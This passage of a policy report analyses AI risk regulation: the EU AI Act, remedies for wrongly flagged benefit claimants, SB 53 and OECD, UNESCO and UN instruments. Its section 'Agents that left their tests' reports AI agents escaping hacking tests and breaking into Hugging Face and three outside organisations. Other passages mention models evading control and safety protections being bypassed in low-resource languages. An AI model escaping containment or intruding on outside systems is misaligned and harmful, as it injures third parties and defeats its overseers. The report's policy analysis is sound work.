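| 95% upper bound | The value of p for which (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 | 5.8% |

A Bayesian starts with an assumption about the probability, here that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and revises it as evidence arrives. The upper bound of 5.8% is more cautious. If the true probability were higher than that, the supplier would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no cases among 50 people.

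Using the upper bound gives a supplier a reason to collect data, because the figure falls below 1% only after the supplier has followed up about 300 people without finding a case. But 5.8% is 29 times the true probability, so a regulator who insisted on this method would overestimate many risks, particularly those of new products from small companies. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. A regulator who saw both 0 and 5.8% would know that the supplier had little evidence.

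This argument is about incentives and isn't evidence that companies behave this way. The Act also offers some protection by requiring providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. The invented city has no such duty. It may process sensitive data to look for bias, but the European Parliament and Council expressly stated that it doesn't have to. The city could therefore lawfully avoid discovering the gap between 7.1% and 2.7%, unless another law, such as equality law, required it to check.

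### What a wrongly flagged claimant can do

Suppose the invented city is in the EU and has stopped an honest claimant's payments for three weeks because of a flag. She can respond in several ways.

| Route | Who responds | What she might get |
|---|---|---|
| The city's published principles | The city, if it wishes | An apology or a voluntary correction |
| A complaint under the AI Act | The market surveillance authority | An inspection of the system |
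| A request for explanation under the AI Act | The city | The role of the score and the main elements of the decision |
| Data protection law | The city, a data protection authority or a court | Her data, an explanation, human review or compensation |
| A rights claim | A court | A reversed decision, a declaration or compensation |

To invoke a principle, she only has to write a letter, and she can do so even if the city has broken no law. A city that cares about its reputation might pay her at once. But if it decides that it treated her fairly, she can't appeal to anyone else based on the principle alone.

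If someone affected by an AI system complains under the AI Act, the market surveillance authority must take the complaint into account in its monitoring, but it doesn't have to decide that person's case. A complaint is therefore more useful for getting the system fixed than for getting that person urgent help.

Article 86 gives the claimant herself a right to an explanation. She can ask the city for a clear account of how the score contributed to a decision that significantly affected her, even if an official made the final decision. Stopping her payments would almost certainly qualify, but opening an investigation might not. The right applies only if the system is high-risk, so a provider that uses the filter also removes the claimant's right. If the payslip program had caused her trouble, she might have to rely on other laws.

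She may also have to wait, because if the city was already using the score before December 2027, it could argue that the Act gives her no right to an explanation until August 2030.

Data protection law already applies. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to human review of many significant decisions that a machine makes alone. This right can apply even when city officials make the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In 2025 it held that a person entitled to an explanation must get one she can understand, and that a complex formula isn't enough. She can also claim compensation if the city harmed her by processing her data unlawfully.

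A human rights or discrimination claim can achieve the most, because a judge can examine the policy as well as the individual decision. In the SyRI case, the claimants won without proving that the system had wronged anybody. But the woman bringing the claim would need a lawyer and evidence of the city's error rates. The city's impact assessment could provide some of that evidence if officials had recorded the gap between minority and other claimants, and if she could get hold of the document.

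### Self-assessment, lawsuits and inspectors

The case for letting organisations assess themselves rests on knowledge, speed and cost. The supplier knows what data its score uses, and the city knows what happens to people after the system flags them. They can correct a problem before the system harms anyone, while an outsider would first have to learn how it works. Inspecting every system would also be slow. A hypothetical regulator with 20 inspectors, each examining ten systems a year, would take ten years to inspect 2,000. Several of the people FRA interviewed also thought the Act would help them assess risks better and compete on equal terms.

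Lawsuits can't replace this work. Benefit claimants are especially unlikely to sue, because they need money from the authority they would be suing. *Recital 58* of the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes such people as typically dependent on their benefits and "in a vulnerable position" towards the authorities. Campaigners and organisations brought the leading cases against SyRI, BOSCO and the South Wales police cameras, so the harms that reach a judge depend partly on what campaigners choose to pursue.

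People who assess their own work have an interest in the result. A supplier wants to sell its system, and a city wants to keep a tool it has already paid for. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) therefore concludes that self-assessment works only when independent bodies with enough staff, money and expertise in fundamental rights back it up.

Under the AI Act, a national equality body can obtain a system's documentation if needed for its work. Since the 2026 amendment, it makes the request to the market surveillance authority, which must collect the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary and pass them on without undue delay. The equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to ask the company directly. In the invented city, an equality body could discover the gap in error rates without waiting for a claimant to sue.

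The threat of a fine also depends on how often anyone checks. Suppose a medium-sized supplier with a turnover of €20 million could save €200,000 by wrongly using the filter. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. This supplier therefore risks at most €600,000. The 2026 amendment extended the lower maximum to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps.

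If authorities caught one such supplier in 20, the fine would average no more than €30,000 across all of them, far less than the saving. Authorities would have to catch one in three for the fine alone to cancel out the saving. A supplier that was caught would also have to do the work it had avoided and might lose customers, so a lower rate could be enough to deter suppliers. But a regulator that can't afford to examine more than a few of the systems in the database won't deter many.

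## Harms to society and rare catastrophes

A wrongly flagged claimant can complain, ask for an explanation or sue because she knows that something happened to her. Some harms from AI affect so many people so slightly that no individual has a case. Others would be so large that no compensation could make up for them.

### One chance in 100,000

The AI Act doesn't specify which event a probability should describe, so the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on the event chosen. Gasiola and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a forecast that gives a 40% chance of rain. The forecaster might mean that it rains at some point on 40% of days like this one, or that it will rain for about 40% of today.

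Suppose the invented city's supplier also sells a chatbot that answers claimants' questions. Fifty cities of the same size use it, and their 5 million claimants each ask it two questions a year. One answer in 100,000 misleads somebody into losing a benefit.

| Event in the invented example | Answers involved | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One answer costs somebody a benefit | 1 | 0.001% |
| A particular claimant loses a benefit this year | 2 | 0.002% |
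| Somebody in the invented city loses a benefit this year | 200,000 | 86% |
| Somebody in the 50 cities loses a benefit this year | 10 million | Almost 100% |

Across the 50 cities, the chatbot will cause about 100 people to lose a benefit each year (10,000,000 ÷ 100,000). The invented city would see about two of these cases and could easily treat them as isolated mistakes. Only the supplier, or a regulator with figures from every city, could find the rest.

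Totals can also be misleading. If human clerks would have made 1,000 such mistakes answering the same questions, the chatbot is an improvement, and a regulator who looked only at its 100 mistakes would be penalising it for being widely used.

Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but the effects add up. Expected risk can capture this accumulation if the assessor counts every interaction, but a severity-first regulator would probably overlook it.

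### When nobody in particular is the victim

The 100 claimants could at least be found and repaid. Suppose instead that a popular chatbot describes one political party a little more warmly than its rival, and that one in 1,000 of its 10 million users votes differently as a result. Those 10,000 votes could decide a close election. Yet no voter has lost anything that a court would recognise, so an assessor who lists only harms to individuals will record no harm. To include this case, the assessor must count a distorted election as a harm in its own right.

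The AI Act leaves room to address harms to society, since its stated aims include protecting democracy, the rule of law and the environment. But the only election-related systems on its list of high-risk uses are those intended to influence elections or voting, so the list doesn't cover a general chatbot with an accidental slant.

Concentrated power is also easy to miss when assessors examine one system at a time. If all 50 cities bought the same fraud score, a claimant who moved to another of these cities to escape a bad score would get the same score there. Each city would assess only its own use, and none would have to record that one company now influences benefit checks on 5 million people.

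Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this kind of influence "private governance". The danger to rights is greatest when people need a service, can't easily replace its provider, and can't see how it makes decisions or get them effectively reviewed. These conditions can exist even when a system makes no mistakes. Marciniak doesn't regard concentration as a violation in itself, and large firms can provide reliable services that smaller ones couldn't afford to offer.

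Environmental harm comes mainly from the data centres behind AI systems. Residents of Santiago, Chile, have contested data centres' use of water in a dry region, and an environmental court required one project's assessment to include its effects on the climate. In parts of London where data centres compete for electricity, shortages of grid capacity have delayed new housing. Data centres do much besides AI, so it's hard to say how much of this harm any one model causes. A planning authority that assesses the whole site is better placed to notice the harm than a supplier assessing a chatbot.

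### Are rights too individual?

Critics of the human rights framework say it can't deal with such harms because rights belong to individuals. In *Bridges*, the judges refused to multiply a negligible intrusion by the number of faces the police had scanned. A voter would struggle to show that a slanted chatbot had changed her vote, let alone wronged her. Also, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions and member states, so a resident can't normally use it against a company that builds a data centre.

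Some rights, however, already belong to groups. Both UN covenants of 1966 begin with the right of peoples to self-determination, and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives peoples a right to a satisfactory environment. The EU Charter protects the right to bargain collectively, which no worker can do alone. Marciniak argues that this right, together with the right to information and consultation, gives employees grounds to demand a say when an employer introduces AI that changes their working conditions.

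States' duties to protect people, known as positive duties, can also cover shared harms. In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had failed in its duty to protect people from the serious effects of climate change. An association of older Swiss women had brought the case, along with four individual women. The court rejected the individual women's complaints because climate change hadn't affected them severely enough to make them victims in the legal sense, but it let the association sue on its members' behalf.

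So human rights judges can deal with a harm that no single actor caused and that millions of people share. But they could rely on decades of climate science and on targets that governments had already accepted, whereas nobody has comparable measurements of how chatbots affect elections. Even the EU Charter's article on the environment, which requires EU policies to include a high level of protection, doesn't make every increase in water or energy use unlawful.

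An ethics principle about society as a whole is easier to write than a right, since a principle needs no claimant. Few authors wrote one, and sustainability and solidarity were among the rarest principles in Jobin and colleagues' collection.

### Rules for what a model can do

The AI Act's risk tiers mostly depend on what a system is for. That suits a fraud score, which has one purpose, but not a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks, including some that its developer never planned. For example, a model that helps students with programming might also help a criminal attack a hospital's computers, a task that no list of intended uses would include.

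The Commission's 2021 proposal graded AI by risk, and the Council and Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act now regulates these models "according to their capabilities", as the European Parliament's research service puts it. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. Such a risk arises from a model's most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broad enough to cover both a skewed election and a catastrophe.

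The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. According to inno3's *Open source and AI*, about a dozen companies exceed this threshold. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because a well-designed small model may be able to do more than an inefficient large one. The Commission can therefore lift the presumption or extend it to other models.

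artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out what the providers of these models must do. They have to test each model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that they must notify the Commission when they are developing such a model. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

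Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The code identifies four risks in particular for them to examine: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts a number on catastrophe. As enacted, it defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

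- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- it carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites this duty as a sign of growing attention to what companies do before release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

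SB 53's numerical threshold makes the law clearer, but the words "single incident" exclude diffuse harms. A chatbot could cause 100,000 people to lose their benefits over a year, or change the result of an election, without creating a catastrophic risk under the law. Developers also still have to judge in advance whether a disaster that meets the threshold is foreseeable.

Developers' capability thresholds avoid some of this guesswork. A company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests its new models for it and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic, for example, set a threshold at the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. The worry is that AI doing AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer check the results.

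Testing for an ability is easier than estimating the probability that somebody will misuse it. But a test can miss an ability, and the company chooses the threshold, runs the test and can rewrite the policy. SB 53 restricts this freedom a little by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Agents that left their tests

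In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get help with the test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations, starting in April, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026).

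That is about one incident for every 47,000 runs. The rate per run is low, but both companies have already had their models hack an outsider during the year. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them, so they could not have complained before then. Neither company reported losses close to SB 53's threshold, although the law includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the incidents it lists.

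The European Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

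It isn't clear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover the incidents because they happened during tests.

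The Commission could reply in several ways. The models involved included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already released when OpenAI disclosed the breach, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. If either company was testing a model it already sold, it would struggle to argue that the test took place before release. Article 55 also requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development, not just from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

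Pistillo argues more broadly that a company puts an AI system into service when its own staff start using it. On this reading, a separate exemption for systems built solely for scientific research is narrow and doesn't cover work on products. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports a similar conclusion, since it excludes models with systemic risk from an exception for purely internal use. But Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) exempts at least some activity before a system is used inside or outside the company, and describes the whole question as open.

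*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) calls the Act's research exemptions vague and notes that the one specific to models with systemic risk appears only in the Act's non-binding preamble.

The lawyers' argument is strongest for models that nobody has yet used outside a test, which are also the models their developers know least about. Product safety law can usually wait until a product goes on sale, because a toy in a factory can't hurt a child at home, but a model can evidently break into somebody else's computers while it is still being tested.

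There is still a good reason for the exemption. Developers discover dangerous abilities by testing for them, and heavy duties could discourage this testing. Legislators could avoid this by regulating only containment. Companies would have to keep test environments secure and report escapes, but could otherwise study their models as they liked.

### Estimating what has never happened

Even a careful developer can't calculate the probability of an unprecedented disaster from past frequency. Suppose ten years pass without an AI catastrophe. If the yearly probability stayed the same, those ten years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only values above about 26%, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. The danger could still be anywhere from negligible to alarming. The actual evidence is weaker still, because each year's models can do things that the previous year's couldn't.

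The range of probability estimates matters because the possible harm is so large. For a disaster that would kill a million people, a yearly probability of one in a million gives an expected toll of one death a year, while one in 100 gives 10,000. Assessors could defend either figure and so reach opposite conclusions about regulation.

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* draws on Black's work to separate risk, which people can measure at least roughly, from uncertainty, which they can't. It argues that calling some effects of new AI systems "risks" is misleading, because the word suggests that somebody knows the odds and can control them. That is a fair criticism of any precise-looking score for an AI catastrophe. Putting severity first doesn't solve the problem, because severity alone can't separate a plausible danger from a far-fetched one.

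Supporters of precaution reply that governments shouldn't wait for good estimates. Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. EU law also uses this precautionary principle to justify preventive measures for health and safety. The principle seems well suited to irreversible harms, because a regulator who acts too early can relax the rules later.

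Precaution also has a downside, because a model that a regulator holds back might have helped to find a medicine or fix a hospital's insecure software. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid every option, since doing nothing is also dangerous.

A regulator that doesn't know how likely a disaster is can sometimes work out how likely it would have to be to justify a safeguard. Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion and the safeguard would halve its probability.

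| Invented yearly cost of the safeguard | Yearly probability at which it pays for itself |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.002% (1 in 50,000) |
| $1 billion | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| $100 billion | 20% (1 in 5) |

People who disagree widely about the danger might still agree on the first safeguard, which could be a more secure test environment. A long halt to AI development would be closer to the last row. Its supporters need either a much higher estimate of the danger or a reason to value the losses at far more than $1 trillion. They may have such a reason, since the worst disasters would kill people and there is no generally accepted price for a life.

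### Present injustice and future disasters

Some critics think that focusing on extreme risk draws attention away from injustices that AI is already causing. Legislators have limited time, regulators have limited staff, and a possible disaster with a million deaths will always rank above 1,400 wrongly flagged minority claimants in the invented city. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* argues more generally that whoever decides which outcomes count as serious risks brings assumptions about whose interests matter, and that marginalised groups seldom take part in that decision.

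Recent legislation gives the critics some support. SB 53 does nothing for people who are treated unfairly by a system that seems accurate. EU legislators postponed the duties that apply to fraud scores, while the Commission gained its powers over the largest models on schedule. But the legislators said they postponed the duties because preparations were unfinished, and nothing suggests that the EU would have finished them sooner if it had ignored catastrophic risks.

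Evidence on public opinion also counts against the critics. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published the results of survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias, which already concerned them more. But the experiments measured what people worry about, not how governments spend money.

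Many measures also serve both purposes. Inspectors who can demand a company's test results can check for both discrimination and dangerous abilities, and a duty to report incidents can cover both. Competition for staff is harder to avoid. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office has been solely responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). If the invented city's chatbot came from such a company, complaints about lost benefits would go to the office that is also investigating escaped agents, and the claimants might have to wait.

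## How the OECD, UNESCO and the UN combine the three

Since 2019, governments have negotiated international texts on AI that combine the three frameworks. The texts usually take their goals from principles, their limits from human rights and their procedures from risk management. They are meant to cover almost every concern about AI, including harms that need different kinds of protection, such as a family losing a benefit through a chatbot's mistake and an escaped AI agent breaking into a company's systems.

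| Instrument | Goals | Limits | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation, 2019 | Principles: five values, from well-being to accountability | Rights, listed alongside other values | Risk management and due diligence |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Principles that rest on human dignity and rights | Rights, which take precedence; no social scoring or mass surveillance | An ethical impact assessment covering risks, including risks to rights |
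| UN resolution and Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Principles in the service of development | Rights: no systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Risk: a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue |
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | Principles: safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Rights and democratic values | Risk management and public reports |

This division is sensible. Fairness gives the invented city's officials a goal, the right to equal treatment rules out some ways of reaching it, and a risk assessment gives them a list of tasks. The division fails if officials can treat the right as one more risk on the list and trade it away.

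All of these texts are soft law, unlike the treaty that the Council of Europe has drafted.

### The OECD adds rights to a list of values

The OECD's member countries adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society had prepared the ground in four meetings. A month later, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers last revised in May 2024, has five principles:

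- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy among them
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability.

The OECD's second principle covers human rights and applies to everyone who plays an active part in building or running an AI system. It lists legal rights that people can enforce in many courts, such as non-discrimination and privacy, alongside aspirations that they mostly can't enforce, such as diversity and social justice, without distinguishing between the two.

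Human rights appear again in the OECD's accountability principle, this time as a type of risk. Under it, companies should manage risks throughout a system's life, including risks of harmful bias and risks to human rights. The OECD moved risk management to this principle in 2024, which makes sense because a company then manages risks in order to answer for how it treats people, as well as to keep its product working.

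The Recommendation doesn't rank the principles. It says they are "complementary and should be considered as a whole", which is little help when they conflict. In the invented city, for example, the new design would reduce wrongful flags from 3,500 to 3,000 but raise the share of honest minority claimants flagged to 12.2%. People could correctly apply the Recommendation either to support the design, citing well-being because fewer people would face an investigation, or to oppose it, citing non-discrimination.

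### Due diligence, seven years later

*OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) now explains in much more detail how companies can put the principles into practice. As Petterson notes in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the guidance also helps them follow the OECD's older guidelines for multinational enterprises, which apply to every industry.

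The OECD set out its general method of due diligence in 2018, and its steps largely match those in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. A company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe and most likely ones. Where human rights are at stake, severity counts most, so the company can set priorities without multiplying severity by probability.

The link to the older guidelines also gives people a place to complain. Each government that adheres to those guidelines must run a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints about multinationals and offers mediation. If the invented city's supplier were a multinational, a wrongly flagged claimant could complain to one. She might get an apology or a promise to change the product, but the office couldn't order the supplier to pay her.

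Australia's contact point, in AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, calls the guidance the most comprehensive available on managing AI risks. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for a stronger text, considers the guidance useful but is disappointed with the final version, which it says fails to identify many of the risks to people and the environment. This complaint matters most for inexperienced companies, because a supplier that doesn't already know postcodes can stand in for ethnicity needs somebody to point it out.

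The OECD (2024) reviewed the Recommendation after five years and concluded that governments were implementing it and that it was a significant and useful reference for national policy. The OECD was judging its own work, but its conclusion has some outside support. For example, the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the one the OECD adopted in 2023. This is good evidence that the Recommendation has influenced legislators, though it doesn't show that AI systems treat people better as a result.

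### UNESCO gives rights precedence

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, is longer and more ambitious. It contains four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. The first value is human rights and dignity, followed by a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies. The principles make the values more concrete, and the policy areas translate them into actions for governments.

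UNESCO's members expected the principles to conflict. They agreed that people should manage them case by case, but within the limits of human rights law. Any restriction of a right needs a lawful basis and must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Governments should also take local customs and religious traditions into account, with due regard to "the precedence and universality of human rights".

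That settles the dispute over the invented city's new design. Avoiding 500 flags can't justify the larger gap, as a human rights lawyer would argue.

The Recommendation also has a proportionality clause for the choice to use AI at all. Whoever makes that choice should be able to show that the method:

- is appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim
- doesn't violate human rights
- suits the context and has a rigorous scientific foundation.

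UNESCO's last requirement is stricter than the SyRI ruling, in which the Dutch judges didn't require the government to prove in advance that its fraud score worked. Under UNESCO's clause, the invented city would need good evidence before it scored anyone.

Public authorities should first ask whether AI is appropriate for the task, and should prohibit any use that would violate their human rights obligations. This partly answers Kaminski's objection that risk regulation assumes the technology will be used. The invented city would have to consider hiring more caseworkers before trying to make the score less harmful.

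The clause ends with the statement that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the guidelines, described this as a ban, according to South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. "Ban" is too strong, since states apply the whole Recommendation voluntarily. UNESCO's members also left both terms undefined, so London's police could argue, against campaigners, that scanning faces at crime hotspots isn't mass surveillance. The AI Act's ban on social scoring is narrower, but companies can be fined for breaking it.

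### One tool for systems and another for countries

UNESCO launched two tools in December 2022 to help governments apply the Recommendation. The ethical impact assessment examines a particular AI system, and the readiness assessment examines a whole country.

The ethical impact assessment combines the three frameworks more fully than any other part of the Recommendation. The assessor works through the principles, looks for risks, and assesses effects on human rights. UNESCO's members also wanted outside review, public participation and, where appropriate, publication. This assessment would require much more of the invented city than Article 27 of the AI Act, under which the city needn't consult claimants or publish the full assessment. But Article 27 will bind public bodies in the EU, while the city could decline to carry out UNESCO's assessment without giving a reason.

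Governments have made far more use of the readiness assessment. In a paper for a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) said that implementation was under way in more than 70 countries, a count that includes countries that had started but not finished. Earlier that year, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), put the number at nearly 60. Donors pay for much of the work. Japan has funded assessments in 24 countries and the Patrick McGovern Foundation in 15, and the European Commission is supporting pilots of both tools in 18, though these groups may overlap.

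| Country | What the readiness assessment found |
|---|---|
| Chile | Ministries had trouble coordinating on data, and the government knew little about how technology affects women, children and sexual minorities |
| Senegal | Farming and environmental tools trained on data from urban, French-speaking areas worked badly elsewhere |
| South Africa | 15% of people had basic computing skills, against about 44% worldwide |
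| Indonesia | Research spending was 0.2% of GDP, and the country needed 9 million more technology workers by 2030 |
| Kenya | 17% of the rural population had internet access, against 44% in towns and cities |

These findings are mostly about capacity, partly because UNESCO selected them for a science commission, but they also bear on rights. A Senegalese farmer who gets bad advice because nobody collected data in her region is harmed by the same kind of data gap as the minority in the invented city. Her government can't correct it without people who know how to test the software.

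The assessments also help governments decide what to work on first. *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) found that the country had no final AI strategy and had fragmented institutions. India's assessors consulted more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*.

UNESCO conducts these assessments with the governments concerned, so they have some of the weaknesses of self-assessment. El Salvador's was a joint project with its national AI agency. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, the assessment credited the country's laws and institutions with strengthening its position in regional rankings. That may well be true, but a government is unlikely to be very critical of itself in a report it helps to write.

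### The UN: a resolution, a compact and a panel

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024, without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. Its goals are "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and faster progress on development. Its clearest limit is based on human rights. It calls on everyone to stop using systems that can't comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to people's rights.

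That sentence contains two different tests. The first is a boundary of the kind that Yeung and Bygrave defend, which no benefit can justify crossing. The second depends on the word "undue", which implies weighing the risk against something that the General Assembly didn't specify.

In September 2024, governments agreed the Global Digital Compact, which commits them to a risk-based approach to AI and to human rights law. They also promised to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 after intergovernmental negotiations and wide consultation, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026).

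The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Their mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so they can estimate risks but can't decide how much risk is acceptable. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Panel (2026) warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for good evidence may get it too late to act.

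The report finds that dozens of governance instruments are already meant to build ethics and human rights into AI, but they are fragmented and their effectiveness is rarely measured. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

The Panel reported in a November brief, summarised in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, that people can bypass models' safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A model that passes its tests in English may therefore be less safe for a country whose officials had no part in designing those tests.

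The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, about 170 states took part. One of its four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and another was human rights, transparency and accountability. Governments thus put safety and rights on the same agenda, but in separate sessions. The foundation compiled its account before the co-chairs had published their official summary. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

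At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of checking them. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, whose makers had earned trust by being held to account. In those fields, regulators manage risk and can keep a product out of use.

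Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so somebody else will have to get the framework negotiated. The United States may be hard to persuade. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI.

### Publishing what companies promised

Through its Hiroshima Process, the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. The OECD opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they identify and reduce risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

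When Wang and colleagues scored companies' promises to the White House, they found that many companies had published too little for anyone to judge. The framework addresses this problem by asking developers the same questions, so an outsider can compare two developers and see which of them avoided a question. But the OECD doesn't audit the answers, and participation is voluntary.

### Transparency: one clause in three versions

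Nearly every text on AI has a clause on transparency, so comparing these clauses is a good way to see how the frameworks fit together. Suppose the invented city flags an honest claimant, stops her payments, and refuses to explain its decision because fraudsters might learn from the explanation.

| Text | What she should get | What could limit it | Who can correct the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | Plain information on the data and logic behind the result, and enough to challenge it | The explanation is due only "where feasible and useful" | Not specified |
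| UNESCO Recommendation | The reasons for any decision that affects her rights | Context, and a possible need to balance openness with privacy, safety and security | A designated member of staff with power to review and correct it |
| UN resolution of 2024 | Notice and an explanation | States are only encouraged to promote this | A human reviewer or some form of redress, where appropriate |

The city could probably satisfy the OECD's version while telling her very little. It would argue that an explanation of the score isn't "useful" if it helps people cheat. She would still be entitled to enough information to challenge the result, but the city could decide how much is enough and whether anyone has to consider her challenge.

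UNESCO's version is harder to evade because it uses each framework for a different purpose. The principle gives the reason for openness and allows exceptions. The risk framework determines how much explanation is due. If a system's effects are lasting or hard to reverse, each decision must come with a meaningful explanation. The rights framework identifies who is owed the explanation and gives her a person to appeal to. If the threat to human rights is serious, the city may even have to share its code, as the Spanish government had to with BOSCO.

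UNESCO's members also agreed that secrecy can infringe the right to an effective remedy and limits where governments can lawfully use AI. The court in The Hague had reached a similar conclusion about SyRI the year before. A city that can't explain its score therefore falls short on transparency and also has a reason to stop using the score.

UNESCO has a full clause on proportionality, while the OECD has only scattered qualifications. Under the OECD's text, safeguards should be "appropriate to the context", systems shouldn't pose "unreasonable" safety risks, and people should be able to override a system that threatens "undue harm". An engineer, a lawyer and a finance director could each interpret those words differently. The OECD's text covers values, rights and risks, but doesn't require anyone to test one against another.

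### What wide agreement costs

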